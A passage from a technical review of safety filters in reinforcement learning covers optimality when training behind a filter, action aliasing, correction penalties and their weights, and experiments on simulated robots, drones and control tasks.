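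Safe learning follows from the definition, because training starts in the safe set and every executed action leads to another state in that set. Learning converges because the filtered environment is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so an existing convergence proof applies once the filtered rewards and transitions are substituted in.

For optimality, consider which actions the learner can bring about in a given state. It can't bring about an unsafe one, because the filter replaces it. It can bring about every safe one, by proposing it. The best achievable value is therefore the same whether the learner chooses among all proposals with the filter or among the safe actions without it:

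$$\max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

This equality holds for any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state. Each problem's optimal values are the fixed point of its side of the equation, and that fixed point is unique because $\gamma$ is below 1. The filtered problem and the original safe problem therefore have the same optimal value in every state. In the speed example, proposals from 0 to 10 still produce every safe speed from 0 to 3, and the best of these earns 3.

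Oh and colleagues note that the convergence result holds only if the algorithm's usual conditions do, including that the learner keeps trying a wide enough range of actions and states. Their examples are Q-learning with a table of values, one form of actor-critic learning and an idealised version of Soft Actor-Critic. Such proofs usually don't cover large neural networks, with or without a filter. The proof also assumes that each tuple pairs the proposed action with the filtered reward and next state. An on-policy learner that stores executed actions is not running its algorithm in the filtered environment, so the theorem does not cover it.

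### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching a fixed target and must not touch any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives and the closer it stays to a circular line, and it must not cross a square wall.

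They compared two filters that both rely on a fallback policy and a safety estimate that they had trained beforehand in the simulator. The value-based filter passes a proposal if the learned estimate rates it safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and passes it if the car can reach a near standstill. A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so this check guarantees safety, whereas the value-based check can be wrong.

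Each filter was used with a Soft Actor-Critic learner. One baseline was Soft Actor-Critic without a filter, where a violation ended the episode. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than both baselines. On Goal, the two filtered learners reached nearly identical returns and at least matched unfiltered Soft Actor-Critic. Constrained Policy Optimization was far behind after the same number of steps and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return.

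These results show that filtered training can keep up with common alternatives, but not how close it came to the best safe policy, whose return is unknown for these tasks. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so an untuned filter might do worse. The step counts leave out the two million steps used to train the fallback policy, at least 13 times the number allowed for either task. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the system and its failure states stay the same, so those steps would not have to be repeated for each task.

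Alshiekh and colleagues reported a similar finding for discrete problems in 2017. Learners with a shield did at least as well as learners without one in every test scenario, and the shield improved learning in most cases.

### The cost of an over-cautious filter

Real filters are rarely perfect. Suppose the filter in the speed example lowers every proposal above 2 to 2, although speeds up to 3 are safe. The learner can then earn at most 2 per step instead of 3. If it makes the same decision forever with a discount factor of 0.9, its best possible return falls from 30 to 20. Further training doesn't help, because no proposal leads to driving at 3.

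The proof extends easily to a filter that is safe but too strict. The optimum is then the best policy the filter can execute, and the permanent loss is the gap between that policy and the best safe one. The number of interventions does not reveal this gap, because once the learner has settled on proposing 2, the filter never intervenes. Its log looks the same as that of a perfect filter with a well-trained controller.

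Over-caution often comes from a pessimistic model. For example, the car can stop before a wall at distance $d$ if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2d}$. If the engineers assume that its brakes are half as strong as they really are, the limit becomes $\sqrt{d}$, and the highest permitted speed at a distance of 8 drops from 4 to about 2.8.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) compared a fixed hand-written shield with Revel, a method that computes improved shields during training and verifies each one. Revel did better on four of ten simulated control problems, and much better on two of them. In a cruise-control task, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible, the Revel controller closed the gap faster and braked later than the controller with the fixed shield, and neither crashed. But outside two simple problems,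 computing new shields took 87 percent of Revel's training time on average.

Some needless corrections do no harm. In the speed example, a filter that raises all speeds below 1 to 1 changes many safe actions, but the best policy still proposes 3 and still earns 3. A safe filter preserves the optimum if it leaves the actions of one best safe policy unchanged in the states that policy visits. Engineers seldom know that policy in advance, so they aim for permissiveness in general. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this aim into a learned filter, rewarding it for keeping the system in the safe set and penalising large corrections.

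### Starting states and rewards

Every training episode also has to start in the safe set. The car with speed 3 at distance 2 from the wall will crash whatever the filter does, and a simulator that places vehicles at random can easily produce such a state. Oh and colleagues start their car well away from the pillars. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the filter to bring the system to a safe state at the end of each episode.

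Outside a simulator, a strong push can take a robot out of the safe set in the middle of a task. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that looks for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm when no action is safe. In its experiments, a humanoid robot learned to give up its balance under a strong push and fall away from a region that represented a person. The theorem doesn't cover such states, because it compares only policies that never fail.

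The reward must come from the executed action. Suppose a programmer mistakenly computes it from the proposed speed, and the filter responds to unsafe proposals with an emergency stop. Proposing an unsafe speed of 10 then earns a reward of 10 while the vehicle stands still, so the learner settles on a policy that keeps the vehicle stopped. The filter works perfectly and the system is safe, but the learner is solving a different problem from the one the theorem describes.

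### Filters and opponents that change during training

The theorem also requires a fixed filter, because the same proposal can lead to a different outcome when the filter changes. If the filter eventually stops changing and the learner keeps exploring, the theorem applies from then on, and the final filter limits what the learner can achieve.

Zhang and colleagues train a neural-network filter and a task policy side by side, holding the filter fixed during each policy update. The policy learns with Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses fresh data, so its updates do not rely on a long record of what earlier filters did. The part that estimates safety reuses old data, but it learns from executed actions, whose consequences do not depend on the filter. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem for a perfect filter and say it gives no guarantee for their own controller, because the learned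 filter is only an approximation.

In one walking task on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the filtered controller reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the return of an unfiltered one. Some of the 3 percent loss may be unavoidable, because only the unfiltered controller was free to enter the protected region. The method does not make training itself safe, since the filter has to learn from examples of unsafe behaviour.

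In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the filter fixed but add an opponent. Two four-legged robots face each other on a small field, and each tries to reach the other's end line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The paper proves that if both players train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own policy, then their executed behaviour is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. As with a single learner, this holds because a better safe policy would have passed through the filter unchanged, so the player could already have used it.

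With learned approximations of such filters, their robots had the highest win rate in simulation against eight other safe-learning methods. However, the guarantee covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe actions. Even a perfect filter is more cautious than it needs to be against a careful opponent, because an action counts as safe only if no move by the opponent could lead to failure.

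### The case that constraints hinder learning

Oh and colleagues cite four papers for the view that hard constraints during training interfere with learning. Some of the objections in these papers concern how a learner is combined with a filter, and the theorem resolves those. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projecting the policy found by Q-learning can lose optimality, because the nearest safe action need not be the best safe action. Suppose speed 1 earns 5, speed 3 earns 2, and the unsafe speed 6 has the highest value. A controller trained without the filter proposes 6, projection changes this to 3, the nearest safe speed, and the vehicle earns 2 instead of 5. A learner trained behind the filter, with its proposals stored, learns that proposing any speed above 3 also earns 2, so it chooses 1.

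Gros and colleagues limit the warning to learning methods that ignore the projection. One of their remedies is to pick the safe action with the best estimated value. For stochastic policies, they recommend combining the score of the proposed action with the value of the executed one, as in the formula that ends the discussion of the Koopman method.

If the filter arrives only after training, the theorem offers no protection. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds what a fixed policy can lose when engineers add a filter to it. Its expected return falls by at most

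$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\bar\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage, and $\bar\delta$ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filter changes the policy's action probabilities. The bound is very loose. A mask that removes half the policy's probability gives a $\bar\delta$ of about 0.69, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$ the bound allows a loss of 106, although driving at 3 forever is worth only 30. For a projection that moves part of a normal distribution onto a single speed, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information.

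While reviewing earlier work, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) warn in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* that a learner detached from its filter could oscillate, constantly pushing towards the constraints. They do not test this. If oscillation lowers the return, the best policy in the filtered environment avoids it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did find less chattering and better final performance when they included the filter in training. If oscillation does not lower the return, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to disappear.

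In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) describe shields that reject unsafe actions and make the policy draw again until an action passes. They say that learners trained with these shields can miss the optimum even with perfect safety information, because the update treats the accepted actions as if they came straight from the original policy. This is the same error as the half-applied mask, and it has the same remedy. The problem is the faulty update, and training with a correct one can still reach the best safe policy.

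The same paper raises the harder problem of uncertain perception. In its driving example, the sensors indicate an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. A filter that allows only actions certain to be safe must forbid acceleration whenever the sensors leave any doubt, even on an empty road. The theorem assumes that the filter knows the state, so it does not resolve this problem. It also does not resolve Anderson and colleagues' complaint that a fixed, conservative shield restricts exploration, which is the permanent loss from an over-cautious filter.

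The remaining objections concern learning speed. Anderson and colleagues argue that when the shield acts, the executed action does not depend on the neural network, so the learner gains nothing useful from that step. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) adds that a filter can block the gradient and make different unsafe proposals indistinguishable, which slows convergence. Neither effect contradicts the theorem, which sets no limit on training time. But a filter can also speed up learning, as on the Circle task, where high rewards draw an unfiltered car towards the wall. Oh and colleagues found a smaller gain on the Goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles.

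### Proposals that the filter makes equal

The theorem determines the best return but not which actions the learner proposes to reach it. With the speed filter's limit at 3, every proposal from 3 to 10 is optimal because each results in a speed of 3. Which one the learner settles on depends on where it started and on chance. This many-to-one mapping is a case of action aliasing, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines for different ways of building projection into training.

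The optimality result therefore holds only if the same filter stays in place at deployment. Both policies were optimal in training, but they perform differently if the engineers replace the projection with an emergency stop, which also meets the definition of a perfect filter. The policy that proposes 3 still earns 3, but the policy that proposes 8 triggers a stop at every step and earns nothing.

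## Lost gradients and penalties for being corrected

The speed filter turns every proposal from 3 to 10 into 3, so the reward doesn't move a learner from 8 to 3. An engineer would still prefer the policy that proposes 3, because it needs no corrections and doesn't depend on how the filter responds to unsafe speeds.

### How action aliasing removes the gradient

A learner improves by finding out which nearby actions do better. Suppose a policy proposes 8 with small random variations, and stores its proposals. It earns 3 for both 7.5 and 8.5, so the critic fits a horizontal line. The policy update follows the critic's slope, which is zero, so the proposal stays at 8. Below 3 the slope is 1, so a policy that starts at 1 climbs past 3 and stops wherever its last step lands.

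Exploration noise makes this slightly worse. If the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, raising the mean helps only the draws below 3, because the filter cancels the increase in all the others. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(a,3)\big] = \Pr(a<3),$$

which is never negative. With the mean at 3, half the draws fall below the limit, so the slope is 0.5 and the learner raises its mean. It goes on doing so until almost no draw falls below 3. Proposing speeds far beyond the limit protects the executed speed from the policy's own noise.

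When an action has several components, aliasing can remove only part of the gradient. Suppose a vehicle chooses a forward speed and a sideways speed, and the filter caps only the forward speed, at 3. The proposals (8, 1) and (5, 1) both become (3, 1), but (8, 2) becomes (3, 2). The learner can still find the best sideways speed, but it can't distinguish between forward speeds above 3. If the filter also caps the sideways speed at 2, every proposal beyond both limits becomes (3, 2), and the learner has no gradient to follow there. In general, when a line leaves the safe region at a right angle to the edge, projection maps every unsafe action on that line to the point where it crosses the edge. At a corner, projection maps a whole wedge of unsafe actions to a single point.

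Aliasing also reduces reward when the best safe action lies inside the permitted region rather than on its edge. Suppose driving at a speed of 2 earns the maximum reward of 3, while driving at the speed limit of 3 earns a reward of 2. A learner that proposes 8 is held to 3 and earns 2. It earns the same for any proposal near 8, so it can't learn from those proposals that a speed of 2 would be better. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues still holds, because the learner can propose 2 and doing so is optimal, but the theorem relies on the learner trying a wide enough range of actions.

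### A filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Hannah Markgraf and five co-authors (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, March 2026), examines this problem by comparing two designs. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the filtered environment described earlier. The other makes the filter the last layer of the policy, so the training code calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one and passes the gradient back through the filter. This is possible because projection is a small optimisation problem whose solution usually varies smoothly with its input.

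For a policy that outputs one definite action $a=\pi(s)$, with parameters $\theta$, the environment design uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\;\nabla_a Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a)\big].$$

The policy design uses

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\;\nabla_a \phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{\hat a} Q_{\text{exec}}(s,\hat a)\big], \qquad \hat a = \phi(s,a).$$

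The extra factor, $\nabla_a\phi$, is the filter's Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each component of the executed action responds to each component of the proposal. For the speed filter it is a single number, 1 below the limit and 0 above it. At a proposal of 8, the critic's slope at the executed speed of 3 may well be 1, but multiplying by 0 discards it. For the vehicle with two speeds and a cap on the forward one, the Jacobian is

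$$\nabla_a\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that some changes to the proposal have no effect on the output. Here it keeps the sideways part of the gradient and deletes the forward part. When both caps are active, all four entries are zero. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) formally described this zero-gradient problem for policies that end in a projection layer, and proposed separating the policy's improvement step from the projection.

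If both critics were exact, the two gradients would be equal, because $Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a)$ is $Q_{\text{exec}}(s,\phi(s,a))$ and differentiating that expression gives the product in the policy design. Critics are not exact, so the designs differ. In the environment design, the critic has to learn the zero slope from data, and a slightly wrong critic may have a small slope that moves the proposal back towards the limit. In the policy design, the zero comes from the filter's own derivative and doesn't depend on what the critic has learned. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in the policy design.

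The paper illustrates both cases with a single state of a quadrotor task, training a critic on random actions and then updating a policy for 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the proposal stalled outside the safe region, and even its projection was not the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, the proposal did not move in the blocked direction.

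Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal value, provided the safe actions in each state form a convex region, one without dents or holes, so that every proposal has a single nearest safe action. Given the same parameters and filter, the two designs execute the same actions, reach the same states and earn the same rewards. Any safe policy available in one is also available in the other, since the filter lets safe proposals through.

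Many algorithms with random actions learn identically under both designs. Both use the score of the proposal, so the updates are the same if the algorithm computes its advantages from rewards and a state-value critic $V(s)$. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, which give the critic an action as input and update the policy using the critic's gradient with respect to that action.

### How a penalty restores the slope

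The usual remedy is a correction penalty, either a fixed amount $c$ or a proportional one with weight $w$:

$$r' = r - c \ \text{ if } a \ne \phi(s,a), \qquad\qquad r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a)\rVert.$$

With a proportional penalty of 0.1 per unit of correction, proposing 8 earns a reward of $3 - 0.1 \times 5 = 2.5$, and proposing 3 earns the full reward of 3. Many papers square the size of the correction but still call the penalty proportional. The table shows the reward for four proposals under the proportional and squared penalties.

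| Proposal | No penalty | Fixed, 0.5 | Proportional, 0.1 | Squared, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −1.9 |

All three penalties make 3 the only best proposal, but they guide the learner differently. The fixed penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for every proposal above 3, so the reward there stays flat. A learner that varies its proposal slightly around 8 earns the same each time and finds the improvement only if a proposal happens to land at 3 or below. The proportional penalty gives the reward a constant slope above the limit. The squared penalty gives it a slope of −1 at 8 but only −0.02 at 3.1, so the learner gets almost no guidance near the limit.

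The penalised reward has to be stored with the proposed action. A learner that stored it with the executed action, pairing a speed of 3 with a reward of 2.5, would undervalue driving at 3. Partly for this reason, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, which subtracts the plain distance with a weight of 1, stores the proposed action in the controller's training data and the executed action in the data for learning a model of the system.

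A penalty in the reward also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to a correction. The critic includes future penalties in its estimate, which becomes $Q_{\text{prop}} - Q_{\text{pen}}$, where $Q_{\text{pen}}$ is the expected sum of discounted penalties. If a car accelerates towards a wall and the filter corrects it three steps later with a penalty of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the value of the earlier acceleration by $0.9^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.36$, even though the filter allowed it.

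With a perfect filter, a penalty of any size leaves the best safe policy optimal. That policy can propose safe actions that the filter never corrects, so it incurs no penalty, and penalties can only lower the return of other policies. The penalty therefore only breaks ties between policies with the same executed behaviour. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make much the same argument, but warn that in practice the penalty's weight affects the trained controller, and that the controller is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

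In the policy design, a reward penalty can't help, because the filter's Jacobian still removes the gradient in the blocked direction. One existing remedy adds the squared correction, $w\lVert a-\phi(s,a)\rVert^2$, directly to the policy's loss. Suppose the speed limit is 3 and the policy adjusts its proposal directly, with a weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1. Each update then shrinks the distance to the limit by a fifth, so a proposal of 8 moves to 7, then 6.2, then 5.56, and approaches 3 without crossing it. If the best speed is 2, the policy never reaches it, because the task gradient is zero until the proposal is below the limit.

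Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead. This is a separate network, trained on proposed actions with the target

$$y = w\,\lVert a-\phi(s,a)\rVert^2 + \gamma\,Q_{\text{pen}}(s',a').$$

The policy update subtracts the gradient of the penalty critic's estimate from the task gradient. Because the estimate includes later corrections, its gradient can be nonzero at the edge of the safe region if acting there makes later corrections more likely. In the illustrations, the penalty critic moved the proposed action into the interior of the safe region, while the added loss term left it on the edge.

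In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) avoid the flat region in another way. They argue that aliasing leads actor-critic methods to overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter has corrected their consequences. Their learner therefore never uses the critic to evaluate proposals. It stores executed actions and trains the policy to imitate them, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. A policy at 8 then moves towards 3 because 3 is the recorded action. This imitation needs no penalty, but it too teaches the policy whatever limits the filter happens to impose.

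### Tests on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks. Two of them, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor in place, have a safe region centred on the target, so the actions that keep the system safe are mostly the ones that perform well. In the seeker task, a point-like robot must reach a goal among three obstacles. At least one obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route passes close to it. In the energy task, the controller runs a battery and a heat pump in a building, and must trade a steady indoor temperature against the cost of electricity.

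They trained TD3, whose policy is deterministic, and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which samples actions from its policy and learns a state-value critic. They trained each variant seven times. The table gives TD3's average return in tests with the filter on; values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the result with the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with reward penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with added loss | Same, with penalty critic |
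|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the environment design did clearly better than the policy design on every task except the pendulum. Several runs of the policy design failed to converge, which fits the prediction that an exact zero gradient is worse than an approximate one. Both remedies for the policy design helped on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, while the added loss did better on the seeker task, where the best action usually lies on the edge of the safe region anyway.

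The reward penalty, which most practitioners would try first, has worked less well with TD3. It helped on the quadrotor, where it cut the average number of corrections per episode from 194 to 46, but made little difference on the seeker. On the pendulum and energy tasks, every weight tested gave a worse average return than no penalty. These comparisons favour the remedies because they show results for the weight that turned out best for each. Results also varied widely between tests, with standard deviations of around 20 on the seeker task.

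A2C gained more from the penalty. On the pendulum, the filter corrected the unpenalised controller 170 times per episode, and the controller's return was −177. A penalty weight of 0.5 cut the corrections to less than one per episode and raised the return to −25. The quadrotor return rose from −66 to about −50, and the energy return rose from −14.1 to −13.4. The two designs gave the same results for plain A2C, as the theory predicts.

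The policy design also made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower because it requires differentiating through the projection, whereas a reward penalty takes almost no time to compute. Markgraf and colleagues describe the plain filtered environment as a strong baseline, particularly where a penalty is hard to scale.

### Filtering, penalties and safe resets on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested the penalty together with two other changes to training. The three changes were filtering every training action, subtracting the squared correction from the reward, and starting each episode with a safe reset, which draws random starting states until the predictive filter can plan a safe path from one. They used Proximal Policy Optimization to train controllers for a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, and ran every combination in simulation.

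The simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight 2 metres long. At each of the 250 time steps, it earned a reward of up to 1 for staying close to the path. The permitted region was 5 percent smaller than the path, so perfect tracking would have broken the constraints. The researchers trained each combination five times and tested every finished controller from 100 safe starting states with the filter on.

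Filtering the actions nearly eliminated violations during training. Safe resets made learning converge faster and raised the final return. Penalising corrections reduced violations, raised the return and made the flight smoother. All three together gave the highest return, the best convergence and the fewest violations. Controllers trained with filtering and safe resets reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than those trained the standard way, and needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to pass a return of 200. A training step with all three changes took about five times as long, because the filter solves a planning problem at every step.

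In a second simulated experiment, the researchers varied the penalty weight. They compared the full method with standard training without a filter, which in some cases included a fixed deduction for each actual violation. The third column measures how abruptly the motor commands change. High values are a sign of chattering, in which a controller keeps pushing against a constraint and the filter keeps stopping it.

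| Training | Return | Rate of change of commands | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Full method, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Full method, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Full method, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
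| Full method, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The gain in return over the best standard controller was about 2 percent, which is small next to standard deviations of about 14 points. Violations during training differed much more. The remaining 0.22 percent of violations occurred because the researchers softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a plan. Heavier penalties consistently gave smoother flight, but the penalty weight with the highest return left more than twice as much command variation as a weight of 100.

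The real drone had to fly a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375. The researchers trained the controllers in a detailed simulation and flew each one five times. Standard training without a penalty scored 263.5, and the full method with a correction weight of 1 scored 316.1, a gain of 20 percent. But standard training with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7 and gave smoother commands, with a rate of change of 143.8 compared with 199.9 for the full method. With a correction weight of only 0.1, the drone chattered almost as much as the unpenalised baseline (234.8 against 237.3), so filtered training alone may do little about chattering. Violations during training fell from 47.7 percent of steps in the unpenalised baseline to 6.3 percent at a correction weight of 1 and 2.7 percent at a weight of 10.

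These experiments support the whole package more firmly than any single part of it, because the comparison with standard training changes three things at once. Only the penalty changes in the weight sweep. All the controllers used an on-policy algorithm that stores proposals, and TD3's results on the pendulum and energy tasks suggest the gains may not carry over to other algorithms.

### A penalty copies the filter's mistakes

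A penalty teaches the learner to propose what the filter would have executed, even when the filter is wrong. The over-cautious filter from the earlier example cuts all speeds above 2 to 2, although 3 is safe. Without a penalty, the learner may settle on any proposal from 2 to 10. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, proposing 3 earns $2 - 0.1 = 1.9$ and proposing 2 earns 2, so the learner settles on 2.

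As long as the faulty filter stays in place, this loses no extra reward. The loss appears when the engineers find the mistake and raise the limit to 3. From then on, an unpenalised policy that proposes 8 drives at 3 and earns 3, while the penalised policy still proposes 2 and earns 2. Aliasing is a nuisance when the filter is right, but here it kept the unpenalised policy from learning the old limit.

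Further training can repair the penalised policy, but it starts at a disadvantage because its critic has learned that the reward falls at speeds above 2. An off-policy learner's replay buffer may also still contain entries that pair a proposed speed of 3 with a reward of 1.9, and the learner has to try speeds above 2 often enough to outweigh them. Engineers who expect to relax a filter can clear the replay buffer when they do, or store the task reward and the correction separately so that they can recompute the old rewards.

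Some corrections do not depend on what the learner proposes. For example, a faulty sensor might cause the filter to slow a robot at random in a certain corridor. Suppose the robot is penalised 1 for each step and 0.5 for each correction. If the route through the corridor takes 10 steps and the filter corrects three of them, the total penalty is 11.5. The robot therefore prefers an 11-step detour with no corrections, although the corridor is faster even with them. A learner that could influence the filter would also gain by stopping it from acting.

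Gadipudi and colleagues found an extreme case of such avoidance when they trained teams of simulated robots with CBF-RL, an existing method that adds two terms to the reward: a penalty for interventions and a barrier term that discourages approaching any constraint. When three robots that sensed only their surroundings had to cross among four obstacles, they reached none of their goals when they controlled their speed directly, and 11 percent when they controlled their acceleration. The researchers' own method reached 95 and 93 percent, so the crossings were passable. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failure to the barrier term, because every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something, and they report the same failure with the training filter still in place. A pure correction penalty is milder because it applies only when an action is corrected, but a learner with noisy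 actions incurs it often when working near an obstacle.

### How large the penalty should be

Zhang and colleagues argue against putting safety into the reward, because a small weight on safety permits violations and a large one makes the policy conservative, so the engineer has to find a value in between. They instead train through their filter on the unmodified task reward. Their argument is strongest against methods in which the penalty is the only protection. With a reliable filter, too small a penalty does not cause crashes, so the engineer can start low, but too large a penalty can still make the policy conservative.

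The speed example shows where that danger comes from. Let the policy draw proposals from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.5, under a proportional penalty with weight $w$. Raising the mean gains reward on draws below 3 and costs penalty on draws above 3, and the two effects balance when

$$\Pr(a<3) = w\,\Pr(a>3), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(a>3)=\frac{1}{1+w}.$$

With a weight of 0.1, the mean settles at 3.67, so most proposals still need correcting. With a weight of 1 it settles at exactly 3, and with a weight of 10 at 2.33. If the engineers then switch off the noise for deployment, the controller trained with a weight of 10 drives at 2.33 and earns 22 percent less than the available reward. In this example, the penalty per unit of correction should be about as large as the reward from one more unit of speed. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards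 and actions, so a value that suits one task may not suit another. If the noise shrinks during training, all three means converge on 3, and the choice of weight matters less.

The drone results follow the same pattern, with the highest return at a weight of 1 and a loss of about 5 percent at 100. Losses are much steeper on the seeker task, as one would expect where good routes run along the edge of the safe region. A2C's return there fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −22.0, −41.3, −50.2 and −56.1 as the weight rose from 0.1 to 2. Corrections rose from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty is meant to reduce them, possibly because a robot that fails to reach its goal spends more of the episode beside an obstacle. Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing performance and safety in this task, and to how well A2C already did without a penalty.

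A large penalty weight can do harm even when safety and performance agree. On the pendulum, TD3 without a penalty needed only 0.01 corrections per episode by the end of training, so a penalty had little left to improve. A weight of 2 still worsened the return from −11.5 to −45.5. A2C on the same task did well with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but its return fell back to −114 at 1 and −156 at 2. The squared loss on the mean of A2C's proposals was far less sensitive to the weight, with returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights, probably because it acts directly on the policy and doesn't change the critic's targets. The penalty critic reduced corrections at every weight on the pendulum and energy tasks, but only at higher weights on the quadrotor. On the seeker, it converged best with a low weight.

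There is less evidence on which form of penalty works best. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that penalising the squared correction worked best in their experiments, but they give no figures for the alternatives. Markgraf and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Markgraf and Althoff, learners with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none. The slopes in the speed example also favour a proportional penalty, at least when the learner starts far from the safe region.

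Some overrides, such as an emergency stop, need no penalty because being overridden already reduces reward. Wu and colleagues rely on this in their robot game, where interventions affect the policy's chances of winning and it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. In the speed example with an emergency stop, all unsafe speeds earn the same 0, so the learner still needs to propose some speeds at or below 3 to discover the difference in reward.

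## How the controller behaves once the override is removed

With the speed filter on, a vehicle that proposes a speed of 8 has the same record as one that proposes 3. Their records differ only once the filter is off. Running the same finished controller with and without the override therefore tests whether it depends on the override. If safety or performance drops a lot without the override, the controller depended on it.

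Even a controller trained without the override may do better with it, because the override prevents crashes, as it did for the untrained policy in the speed example. A drop in performance when the override is removed therefore does not prove that training behind it caused the problem. A full test also compares a controller trained behind the override with one trained without it, with the override off for both.

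### 880 controllers, each tested twice

Hamilton and colleagues built a systematic study around the on-and-off test in 2022. They had tried to replicate earlier papers on safe learning and found that the comparisons were often biased towards the safe method, for instance because only that method was given easier starting states. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

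Their own study covered 88 combinations of task, algorithm, override and training method, with ten random seeds for each. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's initial weights. They tested each finished controller on 100 episodes with the override and 100 without.

The main task was docking one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. The craft starts 100 to 150 metres away and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. It must also obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20, though it can break this limit and still dock. The third task was keeping a pendulum upright.

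Two of the five training methods used no override, and one of those two penalized breaking the safety limits. The other three used an override. One of these had no penalty, one penalized each intervention, and one stored the executed action in place of the proposed one.

The docking tasks used two simplex overrides and two barrier filters. In each pair, an "explicit" version checked the craft against a safe set defined in advance, and an "implicit" version simulated what the backup controller could still achieve. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in successful docking for controllers trained under each override with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

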